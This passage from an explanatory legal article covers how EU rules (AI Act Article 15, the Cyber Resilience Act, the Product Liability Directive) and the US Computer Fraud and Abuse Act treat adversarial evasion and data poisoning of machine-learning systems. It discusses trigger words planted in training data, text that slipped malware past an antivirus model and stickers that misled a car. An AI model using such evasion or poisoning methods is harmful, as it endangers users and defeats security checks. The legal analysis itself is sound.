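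The amendment delayed Article 15's start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as the ranking program, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company could therefore keep selling an easily poisoned ranking program to private employers after December 2027, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Retraining the model to resist an attack might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

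### The Cyber Resilience Act's definition

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers many more products, because it applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to other devices or networks. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements" that a "cyber threat" can exploit. An earlier EU law, which Nolte and colleagues summarise, defines a cyber threat as any potential event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people.

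Unlike CERT/CC's definition, this one doesn't require a violated security policy. It also doesn't refer to coding errors, the developer's intentions or whether a fix exists. "Susceptibility" seems to describe evasion particularly well. If the word has its ordinary meaning, a spam filter that anyone can get past with a fixed block of text has a vulnerability.

Whether the Act covers the filter depends on how people get it. A filter sold as software is a product. A filter that runs on a company's own servers counts as part of a product if, for example, the company also makes the mail app and one of the app's functions needs the filter. Other cloud services come under different EU rules.

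Some of the Act's duties depend on narrower terms. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act starts to apply, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. An attack that requires control over every pixel inside a camera might not meet this test, though the text that got malware past Cylance's antivirus product probably would.

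Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities effectively for a support period, normally at least five years. If they find one in a component from another company, they must report it to that company and deal with it in their own product. Suppose a mail provider buys a model and discovers that "quorvex" gets spam past it. If the model counts as a component, the provider must tell the seller even if it adds a rule to its own filter. The seller can then warn other customers.

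When a security requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the Act's explanatory recitals suggest dealing with the risk in other ways, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. A manufacturer might try to rely on this for a model that nobody can make fully resistant to evasion, but it would have to justify the decision in its documentation.

If a high-risk AI system falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer demonstrates this in its declaration of conformity. This doesn't cover Article 15's requirements for accuracy or for robustness against accidental errors. According to a recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial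 attacks". The 2026 amendment repeated the link between the two laws in the AI Act itself to make it easier to find.

### Whether a successful evasion must be reported

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026*, 2026).

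Suppose criminals found a text like the one that defeated Cylance and used it today to get ransomware past a European customer's antivirus product. The vendor must report a vulnerability if it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The text exploits a susceptibility of the product and the customer didn't agree to the attack, so under the wording of the definition the vendor would probably have to report it.

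A vendor that disagreed could argue that its model had no flaw and scored the file as it was trained to. It could cite the recital on active exploitation, which describes a malicious actor "making use of a flaw" and gives weak authentication as an example. But the binding definition also includes weaknesses and susceptibilities, and recitals only help to interpret that definition.

Every antivirus product misses some malware, so the broad reading could require vendors to report constantly if each missed file counted as proof that someone had exploited a vulnerability. The CVE rules avoid this with an exception for imperfect detection, but the Act's definition has no such exception. A sensible limit would be to require reports of methods that get many files past the product, but not of each missed file. The duty is less than three months old, and no court appears to have ruled on this. The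 Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. Jones Day expects supervisory authorities to consult it, but it isn't binding.

The Skylight Cyber researchers' discovery wouldn't have triggered the reporting duty, because manufacturers don't have to report vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith testing. When the duty does apply, a vendor without a fix would still have to send the first two notices and inform affected users, even if it never found a measure that started the deadline for the final report.

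Poisoning may be reportable as a severe incident. Manufacturers must also report these, including those that affect how they develop a product in a way that increases the risk to users. If an intruder planted "quorvex" in the training data, the company might have to report the break-in whether or not anyone called the resulting model vulnerable. It's less clear that a poisoned web page collected by the developer's own crawler would count.

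### When a fooled product is defective

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, any safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. The test doesn't depend on whether security specialists would call the problem a vulnerability.

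Suppose a car sold in 2027 follows a few stickers into the oncoming lane, as the Tesla did in Tencent's experiment, and a passenger is hurt. The manufacturer could repeat Tesla's argument that drivers should be ready to take over. The court would consider what the instructions told drivers and how people can be expected to use such a car, which may include some inattention. If the car is defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the passenger by blaming the person who placed the stickers.

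A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for evasion in general, which researchers have studied for years, but easier for an obscure trigger in one model. Showing that nobody could have fixed the defect isn't enough for this defence, but the lack of a fix might still matter by lowering the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

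A household robot might learn from a visitor's repeated commands to ignore a safety distance, and later injure a child. Under the rule on continued learning, the manufacturer couldn't simply reply that the robot was harmless when it left the factory. A court could ask whether people are entitled to expect that one visitor can't retrain a robot so easily.

A court also presumes that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred, though the manufacturer can rebut this. A breach of such a requirement in Article 15 or the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore make an injured person's claim easier to prove.

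The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If a spam filter lets a scam through and someone sends their savings to the fraudster, the directive doesn't cover the loss because it is purely financial. If the message instead carried malware that destroyed family photographs, the person could bring a claim but would have to show that the filter was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

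### Whether tricking a model is hacking

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues examined whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking, covers people who fool a learned system without breaking into it. They concluded that the answer was unclear.

The two most relevant provisions of the Act cover access and damage. The access provision punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access they have, and obtain information. The damage provision makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A case generally requires further harm, such as losses of at least $5,000, an injury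 or a threat to public safety, unless the target is a government computer used for purposes such as defence or justice.

Courts have applied the damage provision to people who never broke into anything. Calo and colleagues describe one defendant who jammed a police and emergency radio system and another who directed thousands of e-mails at a single address. They also describe *United States v. Kane*, in which a man found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. There, the court refused to apply the Act because he hadn't bypassed any security measure. Similarly, an evasion attacker uses an ordinary input that the machine handles badly.

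In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the access provision. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, even though his purpose was forbidden, because he was allowed to use the database. The test is whether the relevant part of the computer is open to the person, regardless of why they enter it. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close off part of a computer, or whether contracts and policies can too.

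*Van Buren* made it harder to prosecute someone under the access provision for sending a hostile input through an interface they are allowed to use. The Court didn't decide what the damage provision covers, but it said in passing that the Act's concept of damage is concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. This could help a defendant who caused a model to give a wrong answer without changing anything stored on the computer.

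A break-in to training data is the easiest case. An intruder who uses a stolen password to add "quorvex" messages enters a part of the system that is closed to them, and also impairs the integrity of data by altering the stored examples. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the resulting model was vulnerable.

Someone who publishes poisoned text on their own site never enters the developer's computer. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that copying public web pages probably isn't access without authorisation, because a site open to everyone has no access barrier. That case was about collecting data, but the same reasoning would make it hard to treat an ordinary post as unauthorised access.

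It is harder to say whether the damage provision covers such posts. Calo and colleagues imagine teenagers who send a lender thousands of skateboarding pictures labelled as cautious behaviour, so that its model gives skateboarders better credit scores. One could say that they planted a hidden rule in the lender's system, or that they followed the lender's own rules. A prosecutor could argue that poisoned parameters are an impaired program. That argument is weaker for evasion, which leaves the parameters unchanged. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that the teenagers intended the damage and weren't authorised to cause it, even though the lender had asked the public for examples.

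Calo and colleagues imagine the founder of a driverless-car company defacing stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign, and someone is injured. A court concerned about public safety might treat the light carrying information from the sign to the car's camera as a transmission, though Calo and colleagues think this may stretch the word too far. Because the car's software remains intact, a defendant could also argue that the act injured a person but did not damage a computer.

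If a court applied the Act to the sign, it might struggle to exclude people who wear make-up to confuse face recognition. Physical harm doesn't neatly separate the two cases, because a fooled car may hurt nobody, and the Act doesn't require physical harm when the target is a government security computer. Calo and colleagues worry that someone who wore the make-up past an airport camera could then be prosecuted.

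No US court appears to have decided whether an adversarial example or publicly posted poisoned data violates the Act. The question is often less urgent because other laws cover the same conduct. Defacing a stop sign is illegal whether or not it affects a computer. Prosecutors accused the New Jersey man who wore wigs to pass ID.me's checks of unemployment fraud, which doesn't depend on whether fooling a face recogniser is hacking.

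The uncertainty is a bigger problem for researchers, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exemption for security research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. The EU has a similar problem, and its Cyber Resilience Act encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers.

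Calo and colleagues wanted narrower criminal liability but stronger incentives for companies to resist these attacks. They admitted that this might look inconsistent, but they argued that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for inadequate security, could treat poor resilience to known attacks as an unfair business practice without deciding that tricking a model is hacking. A carmaker could then be responsible for a car that is too easy to fool, even if the person who fooled it had committed no computer crime.
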